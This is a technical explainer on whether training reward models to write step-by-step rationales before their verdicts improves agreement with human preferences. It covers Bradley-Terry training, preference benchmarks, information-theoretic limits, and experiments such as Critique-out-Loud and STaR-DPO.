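# Does requiring step-by-step rationales in a reward model improve its judgements of human preferences?

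## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to require a rationale from it?

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers so that developers can steer the language model towards answers people prefer. It stands in for human readers, who could not judge every answer that a training run produces. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) calls a necessary but opaque tool behind ChatGPT and Claude. In RLHF, a training algorithm adjusts the language model, known as the policy, until its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The scores can also be used without further training, as in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

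A traditional reward model returns only a number. A newer kind writes out reasons before giving its verdict, which is either a choice between answers or scores that imply one. The text before the verdict is the rationale, which papers also call a critique, a chain of thought or thinking. A rationale is appealing because a score alone, such as 4.48, doesn't show why an answer received it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the rationale also makes the verdict more accurate.

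### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts with people, who see a prompt and two answers and choose the answer they prefer. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. The scale had no midpoint because the researchers wanted annotators to look hard for small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by declaring both answers invalid. They also wrote down the reasons for their choices.

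The raw choices were noisy, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were more than two points apart, and the 22% of samples where the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs with a kappa of 0.878. Cleaning like this gives a model a clearer signal, but it also removes many comparisons on which people really differ, so the remaining labels show more agreement than there was among the people who did the labelling.

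The usual way to turn such pairs into a scoring function is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and that the scores fix the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

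Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. To build the model, developers take a language model, swap its word-predicting output layer for a layer that produces one number, and adjust the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs, where *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one:

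$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the human choice a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the annotators had preferred the other answer, the model would have given their choice a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would be about 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the answer the annotators rejected, so the training signal is more than twice as strong when the model is mistaken (0.69 against 0.31).

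Wang and colleagues also multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, so that a pair marked "better" counted twice as much as one marked "slightly better". Other researchers use single answers instead of pairs and train the model to predict the rating an annotator gave each answer.

The loss does not include the reason for a choice. If annotators tend to pick accurate answers, and accurate answers in the data tend to be long, a model can lower its loss by learning to reward either accuracy or length. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48 and the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, at 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model was almost indifferent between the two short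 sentences (a probability of 0.5025 for the correct one) and favoured the longer false version over the correct sentence by about 55 to 45.

### One comparison, four kinds of judge

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair of answers simple enough to follow through each type of model. A user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins."

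A **scalar reward model** takes in a prompt and one answer, and outputs a number as the answer's score. To compare two answers, it scores each one separately. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, A is the preferred answer, but the model outputs no text explaining why. Some papers call this a discriminative reward model.

A **generative reward model** without a rationale receives the prompt and both answers at once, with an instruction to name the better one. Its verdict is the next token, "A" or "B", and the probabilities of those two tokens show how strongly it favors one answer. Developers train it as they train any language model, by raising the probability of the correct token. If it puts 0.69 on "A" and people chose A, its loss is again 0.37. Unlike a scalar reward model, it doesn't give each answer a fixed score. A scalar model that ranks X over Y and Y over Z must rank X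 over Z, but a model that outputs only letters can rank Z over X.

A **reasoning reward model** gets the same input but must write a rationale before it chooses. The one Mahan and colleagues trained first described A as thin and B as more informative. It then noted that the user had asked for two species and that B named three, and it chose A.

A **prompted judge** is a general language model that has not been trained on preference pairs. Here it was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same underlying model before any such training. It worked through a list of criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail), repeatedly credited B with more detail, and chose B, which Mahan and colleagues count as wrong.

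They picked this pair for display, so we can't tell from it how often each model is right. The last two models both wrote reasons and differed in their training, so we also can't tell from their disagreement what a rationale contributes. Measuring that requires comparing the letter-only model with the reasoning one, with both trained from the same base model on the same preference pairs. Leaderboards seldom allow this comparison. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for instance, classes prompted judges such as GPT-4o as generative reward models, and ranking those against scalar models mixes the effect of writing reasons with differences in size, base model and training data.

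### Judging one answer or two

The scalar model in the example works pointwise, scoring each answer separately. The other three work pairwise, judging both answers together. Whether a model works pointwise or pairwise doesn't determine whether it writes a rationale first, since a model can also critique a single answer and then score it.

Pairwise judging lets a model weigh a specific difference, such as two species in one answer against three in the other. It also makes the verdict depend on the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues found a slight order bias in their human data, where the second answer won 41.6% of the tasks and the first won 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second answers. They cite earlier work that put the bias between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice with the answers swapped, which doubles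 the cost.

Comparing every pair of answers also takes more judgements than scoring each answer separately. Picking the best of 32 answers takes 32 pointwise scores but 496 pairwise comparisons. RLHF algorithms also typically need a numerical reward, which a pairwise judge does not directly supply. Mahan and colleagues point to a way to get one by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula, so that an answer with probability *p* of beating a fixed reference answer receives a reward of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.69 converts back to the gap of 0.8. For a model that writes rationales, *p* can come from sampling many of them and counting how many favour the answer.

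### Three ways to require a rationale

The lightest form of the requirement is an instruction at test time. The prompt changes from "name the better answer" to "explain, then name the better answer", and the model's weights stay the same. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used two prompts that differ in roughly this way. One asked only for the preferred answer, and the other told the model to write its own solution, analyse both answers and then decide. The second prompt adds more than a rationale, because the model can also compare both answers with its own solution.

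Developers can also train the model to imitate rationales. Each training example then contains a rationale *r* as well as the correct verdict *I*, and the loss has a term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(r \mid x, y_1, y_2) - \log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns. A rationale runs to dozens or hundreds of tokens and the verdict to one or a few, so most of what the model learns from this sum concerns how to word reasons. Much therefore hangs on where the rationales come from. Wang and colleagues used the ones their annotators had written. Mahan and colleagues tried several sources, among them GPT-4 and a model that saw the correct verdict first and had to justify it. They also used a method called STaR (for Self-Taught Reasoner), in which the model samples its own rationales and trains on those that ended in the right verdict.

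In the third form, training rewards a rationale for its content. This requires a way to grade reasons, and the obvious one is to compare them with the reasons people gave. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how closely a model's critique matches a human critique of the same pair. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt that reduces an evaluation to a list of specific points backed by evidence and discards vague remarks such as "needs improvement", so that a grader has something definite to check.

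Outcome-only training looks similar but does not judge the rationale's content. The model writes a rationale, but the reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct. One of the methods in *Generative Reward Models* works this way, raising the probability of rationales that led to correct verdicts and lowering the probability of those that did not. This signal is weak because a model can easily choose correctly between two answers by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that models often picked the preferred answer while giving a flawed critique. This kind of mismatch almost never occurred in solutions to math problems, where a wrong method rarely produces the right number. "Flawed" here means that the critique differed from the human one, which is a harsh test when two people can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

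Research on this question tends to conflate two claims about rationales. The first is that they improve the verdicts, so a model that writes reasons first should agree with held-out human choices more often than the same base model trained on the same pairs to answer at once. The second is that they only make the verdicts inspectable, so accuracy stays the same or even drops a little, but a person can read the reasons and catch a bad one. Wang and colleagues collected written justifications to make their data easier to interpret, then tested the first claim by checking whether training on them made a better reward model. Reasons that had no influence on the verdict are of little use to an inspector.

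### What the test labels record

Researchers usually test reward models on public benchmarks, and the claim that rationales improve verdicts means different things on different benchmarks. RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and JudgeBench come from the papers already named. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, built mostly from prompts that no earlier test had used. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two separate halves. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced HelpSteer3, a collection of human-annotated preference data across many tasks and languages, whose validation set also serves as a test.

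| Benchmark | What one item looks like | Chance score | Who or what made the labels | What a label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues | A prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer (2,985 prompts) | 50% | Ratings and answer keys from older datasets, with human checks | Mostly correctness or another checkable reason, such as a bug or a proper refusal |
| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | A prompt with one right and three wrong answers (1,865 prompts, some with several right answers) | 25% | Varies by domain: agreement of two language models, checking programs, majority votes with manual review, rubrics | Correctness |
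| RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues | A right and a subtly wrong answer, each in three styles, giving nine comparisons (1,327 prompts) | 50% | Human checks for chat, unit tests for code, known answers for mathematics | Correctness |
| RMB, by Zhou and colleagues | Two answers, or one winner and a list of at least two losers (over 18,000 pairs) | 50% for pairs, a third or less for lists | GPT-4, scoring each answer on a five-point scale | A model's estimate of human preference |
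| JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues | A right and a wrong answer from the same model to a hard question (350 pairs) | 50% as published | Answer keys and tests, with GPT-4o-mini as a second check | Correctness |
| PPE, human half, by Frick and colleagues | Answers from two chatbots to a user's prompt (16,038 pairs) | 50% | 6,120 people who voted on the website Chatbot Arena | Human preference |
| PPE, correctness half, by Frick and colleagues | 32 answers from one model, from which the test draws right-wrong pairs (2,555 prompts) | 50% for pairs | Checking programs | Correctness |
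| HelpSteer3, from *HelpSteer3-Preference* | A prompt with two answers | 50% | Human annotators | Human preference |

Chance on JudgeBench is 50% for a scalar reward model, whose scores don't depend on the order of the answers, but lower for a pairwise judge. Tan and colleagues run each pairwise judge in both orders and count a contradiction as an error, so a judge that guessed at random each time would pass only a quarter of the items, and one that always chose the first answer would pass none. A pairwise judge that scores below 50% may therefore be inconsistent without being worse than random guessing.

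Only two rows in the table record what people preferred. The first RewardBench also included older test sets of human choices, at half weight, but later users of the benchmark, including Wang and colleagues, report the average of the other four sections. The remaining rows measure correctness or, in RMB's case, a language model's judgement. Frick and colleagues connect correctness to preference by assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That assumption is reasonable for a proof or a program, but it doesn't help with choosing between two competent condolence letters, or with predicting the choices of crowd voters who lack the time or training to spot an error. Tan and colleagues built their benchmark because they think crowds are a poor guide to correctness on hard questions. If they are right, a model that gets better at finding errors could agree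 with the crowd less often.

This difference matters for rationales because writing one can help the reward model solve the problem it is judging, as on a mathematics question. Tan and colleagues found that a judge's overall accuracy closely followed the same model's ability to answer the questions unaided. A gain on JudgeBench or RM-Bench can therefore come entirely from better problem-solving. Such a gain would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the model had become better at predicting which of two sound answers a person will prefer.

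On a sample of 200 pairs from RMB, GPT-4's labels agreed with those of three human annotators 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. That agreement is respectable, but roughly one label in four went against the human choice, and a reward model that shares GPT-4's habits will be marked correct on some of those.

Human labels have the opposite problem, a low ceiling on accuracy. If seven people in ten prefer answer A, a model that perfectly predicts the majority will match a single random voter only 70% of the time. Lambert and colleagues cite a ceiling of 60% to 70% for older human-preference test sets, which they attribute to disagreement among annotators. A score of 68% on human votes may therefore be close to the best any model could do, while the same score on JudgeBench means the model missed almost a third of the errors.

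## Why might writing out reasons make a judgement more or less accurate?

A rationale that a reward model writes at test time adds no new information, because it comes entirely from the input and the model's weights, which a model that answers immediately also has. Rationales used in training can add information when people or stronger models wrote them.

### The limit at test time

Let *x* stand for the whole input (the prompt and both answers), *z* for the answer people prefer and *r* for the rationale. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a rationale that the model samples from *x*,

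$$I(z;\, x, r) = I(z;\, x) + I(z;\, r \mid x) = I(z;\, x)$$

The middle term *I(z; r | x)* is zero because, given *x*, the model samples the rationale at random, independently of what people chose. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information it holds about something else. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), a textbook-style introduction, notes that the theorem needs only this conditional independence, so it covers random sampling as well as fixed calculations. A judge that searches the web while it writes is not subject to this limit, because the search results are new input.

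The theorem takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with an encrypted message. The ciphertext contains everything the plain text does, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but any real reader predicts far better from the plain text. They therefore define information relative to a set *V* of predictors that someone can actually use. If *t* is the decryption step and *Y* is what the reader wants to predict, then

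$$I_V(t(X) \to Y) > I_V(X \to Y) \approx 0$$

For a scalar reward model, *V* is roughly what one pass through the network can compute. If an answer contains a proof with a false step, the input has enough information to show that the proof is wrong, but the model may not find the step in one pass. It can find the step by writing a rationale that works through the proof line by line. Any test-time gain from self-written rationales must come from this kind of extra computation or from better use of what the model already knows.

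### What rationales can add during training

Several rules can fit the same labels, and a written reason can rule some of them out. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, put a number on this. In standard learning theory, the examples needed to bring the error rate down to ε grow as *d*/ε, where *d* measures how many rules the learner has to choose between. With rationales in the training data they grow as *d*/*I*(ε), where *I*(ε) is found by taking every rule that gives wrong verdicts on more than a fraction ε of inputs and asking how easily its rationales and verdicts give it away:

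$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{\text{wrong rules}} \; -\log P(\text{same verdict and same rationale as the true rule})$$

Suppose people choose the more accurate answer, and the hardest competing rule to eliminate is "choose the longer one", which gives the same verdict on 95% of pairs. Labels alone distinguish the two rules on only 5% of pairs, so ε is 0.05. If the rules match in both verdict and rationale on only 10% of pairs, *I* is −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.3, and rationales reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 46. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the rule behind the labels also produced the rationales. People who explain a choice afterwards may give reasons that had little to do with it, in which case the reduction is smaller.

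Rationales that a model writes itself add no such information, even if developers keep only those that end in the right verdict, as in the STaR method. That filter uses labels the learner already had. Training on the rationales can still change what the model learns, and one experiment suggests that it does. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model explain the labels in its own training set. They then trained it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and added a loss for predicting the explanations. With 3,000 pairs, the model won about 60% of comparisons against its starting version. Without explanations, it needed 9,000 pairs to reach that rate. Rationales from two other small models worked slightly less well than the model's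 own.

The content of the explanations mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the explanations between pairs, the model trained on them won fewer than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on matching explanations. When they reversed the meaning of the explanations, the resulting model won 10% and lost 87%. This is indirect evidence about reward models, because the experiment trained a policy and used GPT-4o to judge the outcome. But the policy wrote no rationale before answering, so extra computation at test time can't explain its gain.

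### The verdict as a sum over rationales

A model that writes a rationale first could have written many others. Its overall probability for a verdict is an average over all of them:

$$p(z \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, r)$$

The term *p(r | x)* is the probability that the model writes rationale *r* for this input, and *p(z | x, r)* is the probability that it then gives verdict *z*. In the earlier question about two ocean species, answer A named two and answer B named three. Suppose the model counts the species in 60% of its rationales and then chooses A with probability 0.9. In the other 40%, it praises B's extra detail and then chooses A with probability 0.2. The overall probability that it chooses A is the sum 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

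Training can improve either term, by making relevant rationales more likely or by making the verdict follow from them more reliably. If *p(z | x, r)* is the same for every *r*, the rationale has no effect on the verdict. The sum has too many terms to compute, so a judge samples one rationale or a few. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called LatentRM on a lower bound of this sum.

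### Where a gain could come from

**Writing out reasons gives a model more steps of computation.** A transformer, the network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that this limits how many calculations can build on one another, and that writing *T* intermediate tokens raises the limit to *T*. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to scalar reward models, which must assess an answer in a single pass.

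The length of a rationale affects how much computation it can add. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer gains little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate a machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state. The base-2 logarithm of 2,000 is about 11, so a one-line rationale for a 2,000-token input looks closer to the logarithmic case, though the theorems describe growth and don't set a threshold for any particular comparison. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unbounded. These results concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and several rest on unproven conjectures. They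 give more reason to expect gains in judging proofs and programs than in tasks such as comparing two condolence letters.

A reward model could in principle benefit from the extra tokens in a rationale even if the words are irrelevant to its verdict. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), transformers learned to solve specially constructed problems perfectly when they could produce meaningless filler tokens before answering, and failed without them.

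A model that writes a rationale can assess accuracy, completeness and tone separately, so a single striking feature is less likely to decide the comparison. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models critique each answer for instruction following, truthfulness and helpfulness, then trained a scalar reward model on the answers with the critiques appended. When training data were scarce, one high-quality critique was roughly as useful as 40 ordinary preference pairs.

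That figure can't be credited to the criteria alone, because a separate model wrote the critiques in both training and testing. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped most overall. When the reward model started from Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model that had already had fine-tuning and preference training, the version without critiques beat every version with them on four of five test sets. The gains look more like knowledge transferred from a strong critic to a weak reward model than a general benefit of itemised judgement.

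**Skills from earlier training.** Language models learn to solve problems and explain mistakes by producing text, which a scalar reward model can no longer do. Writing a rationale lets a judge use those skills. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same Qwen3 models as judges with their reasoning mode on and off. One question depended on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers up to 50. With reasoning off, the judge preferred the more detailed answer, even though that answer miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning on, the judge calculated ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8 and chose correctly. The prompt for the non-reasoning mode still asked for a short explanation, so the comparison is between brief and extended reasoning.

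Training a reward model to imitate rationales can reduce overfitting because it adds a text loss to the preference loss. The preference loss alone can reshape the network's internal representations around any shortcut that fits the labels, such as length. The text loss penalises changes that damage the model's ability to write. Ankner and colleagues keep it partly to stop the model from overfitting to scores. A text loss also works without rationales. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes a scalar reward model that keeps its language output layer and trains it on the preferred and rejected answers themselves. If a reasoning model beats a plain scalar model, the text loss may account for part of the difference, so a fair comparison would give the scalar model a text loss too.

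### Averaging and voting

Sampling several rationales and combining the verdicts brings the judge closer to the full sum. Suppose each of five independent votes on a pair is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right when at least three votes are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68$$

If each vote is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives 32%. Voting therefore makes the judge's more likely answer on a pair even more likely, whether or not it is correct. On a test set split evenly between the two kinds of pair, average accuracy is exactly 50% with either one vote or five.

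Adding votes can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. If a single vote is right 85% of the time on 60% of pairs and 45% of the time on the other, harder pairs, its overall accuracy is 69%. Five votes raise that to about 75%. As still more votes are added, accuracy falls towards 60%, because the judge becomes almost certain to be wrong on the hard pairs. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this rise and fall in practice, as extra calls improved results on easy queries and worsened them on difficult ones.

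Ankner and colleagues averaged the scores from up to sixteen critiques per answer. On RewardBench, only the reasoning category improved, by at most 0.70 percentage points for their 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 70-billion one. There, only problems with answers of one or two sentences gained consistently from more critiques. On problems with longer answers, accuracy declined after eight critiques. They counted sentences as a stand-in for reasoning steps, which is only a rough measure of difficulty, but averaging didn't correct errors the critiques shared.

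### How reasons can lead a judge astray

A language model writes from left to right, and each sentence affects what comes next. A rationale that opens by praising B's detail makes further praise of B more likely, and then a verdict for B. In the ocean-species example, a judge that could compute the whole sum would give A a probability of 0.62 and choose it every time. A judge that writes a single rationale and takes the likelier verdict after it chooses A in only 60% of runs. A single rationale also distorts the strength of the preference. Under the log-odds formula, 0.62 converts to a reward of 0.49, but a single rationale gives either 2.20 or −1.39. Early commitment can make a weak preference look strong, and researchers have measured this kind of narrowing in judges' score distributions.

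Some criteria are also easier to put into words than others. It's easy to write that B gives more examples, but hard to say why one joke is funnier than another. A judge that bases its verdict on what it has written may therefore give too much weight to length, detail and format. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, whose preferences can shift when they have to give reasons. Results from Just and colleagues show how strongly stated criteria can influence a model. Their general rationales often mentioned clarity and conciseness, and on one dataset the model trained with rationales wrote answers less than a fifth as long as those of the model trained without them. Whether that is an improvement or a new bias depends on whether people wanted shorter answers.

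Longer reasoning also leaves more room for irrelevant considerations. Zhang and colleagues show a multiple-choice question about sensory testing in medicine that the judge got right with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it decided that the user was mainly asking about vibration sense, faulted the correct answer for choosing a different option, and picked the wrong one. They think the reasoning widened the scope of the evaluation too far. The error could equally have come from a gap in the judge's medical knowledge that only affected its verdict when it reasoned at length, and one case doesn't show how often either happens.

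### Four explanations and their predictions

If a reasoning reward model does better than a direct one, the gain could come from computation at test time, from an inductive bias (a tendency to learn one rule rather than another from the same labels) or from a teacher's knowledge. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes one condition at a time. If the reasoning model does no better, its rationales may still help people inspect its judgements.

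Two of those changes can be misleading. A model trained to reason first may do badly when forced to answer at once because it has never practised doing so, which would look like an effect of lost computation. A better test also trains the model to give direct verdicts. Critiques described as self-written may also draw on another model's knowledge. Ankner and colleagues trained their final model on its own critiques, but only after it had learned to imitate critiques by Llama 3.1 405B, so its weights could already have contained knowledge from that model.

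| Explanation | With few labels | On out-of-distribution data | With self-written rationales and no earlier teacher | With the rationale suppressed at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time computation | A gain even with no preference labels, which persists as labels accumulate | A gain wherever the comparison takes several steps to check | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Inductive bias | The largest gain, which shrinks as labels rule out rival rules | A large gain if the rationales favour a rule that still holds, and a loss if they favour a shortcut | The gain can remain, since the training objective still differs | Most of the gain remains |
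| Knowledge borrowed from a teacher | A large gain, which shrinks as labels supply the same knowledge | A gain where the teacher is competent, and little or none elsewhere | The gain disappears | The gain remains if training put the knowledge into the weights, and disappears if the teacher writes the rationales at test time |
| Interpretability only | No gain | No gain | No gain | Accuracy stays the same, but readers lose the reasons |

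## Does a reward model trained to write rationales beat the same model trained without them?

Three research groups ran this comparison in 2024, and a fourth published one in 2025. Each trained a reward model to write reasons before its verdict, then compared it with a model trained from the same weights on the same pool of labels without writing anything. The reasoning models mostly did better. Their lead was largest on questions unlike the training data and close to zero on held-out pairs from the training source. Most of them also had either text from a stronger language model during training or 32 votes at test time, which accounts for a good part of the gains.

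### Adding a critique to a scalar model

One way to test rationales is to keep the scalar reward model and give it a critique to read before it scores. Ankner and colleagues did this with Critique-out-Loud. The model reads a prompt and one answer and writes a critique of the answer. A small output layer, the score head, then turns the prompt, answer and critique into a number. Training has three stages:

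1. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, writes a critique of every answer in the training set, and the reward model learns to imitate these critiques.
2. The reward model writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the larger model's.
3. The researchers add the score head and train the whole model on the new critiques with two losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w) - r(x,y_l,c_l)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

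The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critiques *c_w* and *c_l* added to the inputs. The second term, weighted by λ, is the usual loss for predicting text, applied to the critiques.

The prompts came from two public collections, UltraFeedback (mostly general instructions) and UltraInteract (mathematics, code and logic). Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and the 405B model chose the better one, so no person labelled the training pairs. The researchers tuned the scalar and critique models separately and trained each with two random seeds.

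The critique model beat the scalar model on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 at 70 billion. It scored higher in every category, and the 8B critique model beat the 70B scalar model on chat and safety.

The improvement was much smaller when the reward model had to select answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote sixteen answers to each of 500 difficult user requests from the ArenaHard test, and the reward model picked one answer per request. The 405B model then compared each pick with an answer from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The critique model's picks had a win rate 1.84 points higher than the scalar model's when both reward models were 8B, and 0.89 points higher when both were 70B. The improvement may be smaller here partly because sixteen answers from one model tend to resemble each other more than a benchmark's right and wrong answers do.

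When Ankner and colleagues skipped the second training stage and trained the score head on the 405B model's critiques, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. The drop at 8B more than erased the gain, leaving the model about a point worse than a scalar model without critiques. The score head had been trained on good critiques but then had to use the model's own weaker ones. The drop also shows that the score depends on the critique, because a score head that didn't use the critiques would have been equally accurate either way.

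A reward model can score the better answer higher even when its critique is wrong. Ankner and colleagues show a randomly chosen RewardBench question that asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. One answer gave −2, which is correct, and the other gave −1. The 8B model's critique of the second answer called −1 the only valid solution, although one less than twice its reciprocal is −3. The model still scored the correct answer higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference gives a probability of only 0.504 that the correct answer is preferred, but neither critique identified the error, so something other than the stated reasons must have produced the difference.

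### What labels teach without reasons

Critique-out-Loud has no verdict-only counterpart, which would be a generative reward model that names the better answer without giving reasons. Mahan and colleagues trained one alongside scalar and reasoning models, all from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their main training set was UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs labelled using GPT-4's ratings. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore measures agreement with GPT-4 and provides little direct evidence about human preferences.

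Before any training, writing rationales made the model much more accurate. It matched the labels 52.25% of the time, barely better than chance, when it had to answer immediately with a letter. Having it write reasons first, and taking the majority verdict from 32 rationales, raised this to 67.75%. On RewardBench, the same change raised accuracy from 60.60% to 75.18%.

On UltraFeedback, training removed the advantage of writing rationales. The scalar model, the verdict-only model and the best reasoning model all reached about 73% to 74% accuracy. Training on labels alone improved the verdict-only model by more than 20 points, which put it ahead of the untrained judge that wrote rationales. If rationales helped mainly by adding computation, they should still have helped after training, but they made no measurable difference on pairs like those in the training data. Noise in GPT-4's ratings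 could also have limited all three models to about the same accuracy.

The reasoning model's results depended heavily on how it was trained. Mahan and colleagues tried two methods based on STaR. They split the training pairs into three parts and ran one round of training on each, using the latest model to write rationales and verdicts for that part.

**STaR-SFT** (supervised fine-tuning) is plain STaR, which trains the model to imitate only the rationales that ended in the right verdict. After three rounds it scored 67.4%, no better than the untrained judge. Guessing gets half of all pairs right, so many of the rationales it kept were probably poor. The method also trains the model only on the kind of text it already writes.

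**STaR-DPO** learns from the failures too. It takes a rationale *r_w* that led to the right verdict *I_w*, pairs it with a rationale *r_l* that led to the wrong verdict *I_l*, and applies direct preference optimisation to the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_w, r_w \mid x, y_1, y_2)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(I_l, r_l \mid x, y_1, y_2)}\right)$$

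Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it, and β controls how far the model can drift from that copy. In the ocean-species example, training would raise the probability of a rationale that counts the species and picks A, and lower the probability of one that praises B's extra detail and picks B. STaR-DPO reached 73.9%. Both methods used the same labels and prompt for writing rationales, so the 6.5-point difference must come from the training method, most plausibly from STaR-DPO's use of wrong verdicts.

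### Questions unlike the training data

The models' scores differed on RewardBench, which none of them had trained on. After training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO scored 81.9%, the verdict-only model scored 78.9%, and the scalar model scored lower. The paper reports 77.8% for the untrained judge in this comparison. The verdict-only model did about as well as STaR-DPO on chat, hard chat and reasoning questions. Most of the difference came from safety questions, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0% and the best model without rationales scored 81.8%.

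Training on UltraInteract produced a much larger contrast:

| Model from Mahan and colleagues | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | about 94% | below 50% |
| Verdict-only | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Untrained judge, with reasons | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| STaR-DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% |

Neither of the first two models writes a rationale, so the difference of more than 20 points between them comes from the generative format. The verdict-only model keeps its original language output layer and judges both answers together, while the scalar model scores each one separately. The further 16.4 points between the verdict-only model and STaR-DPO come from the rationale, the way the model learned to write it and the 32 votes. STaR-DPO scored about four points lower on familiar data but far higher on unfamiliar data. Outside reasoning, it scored 75.0% on RewardBench,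 three points less than the untrained judge.

The scalar model's score below 50% on a two-way choice means that it had learned something that made it favour wrong answers. A plausible cause is the format of the answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noted that people wrote most of the correct answers and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and that the two kinds present the final result in different formats. A model that favoured GPT-4's format would fail systematically, although nobody has shown that this happened to the scalar model.

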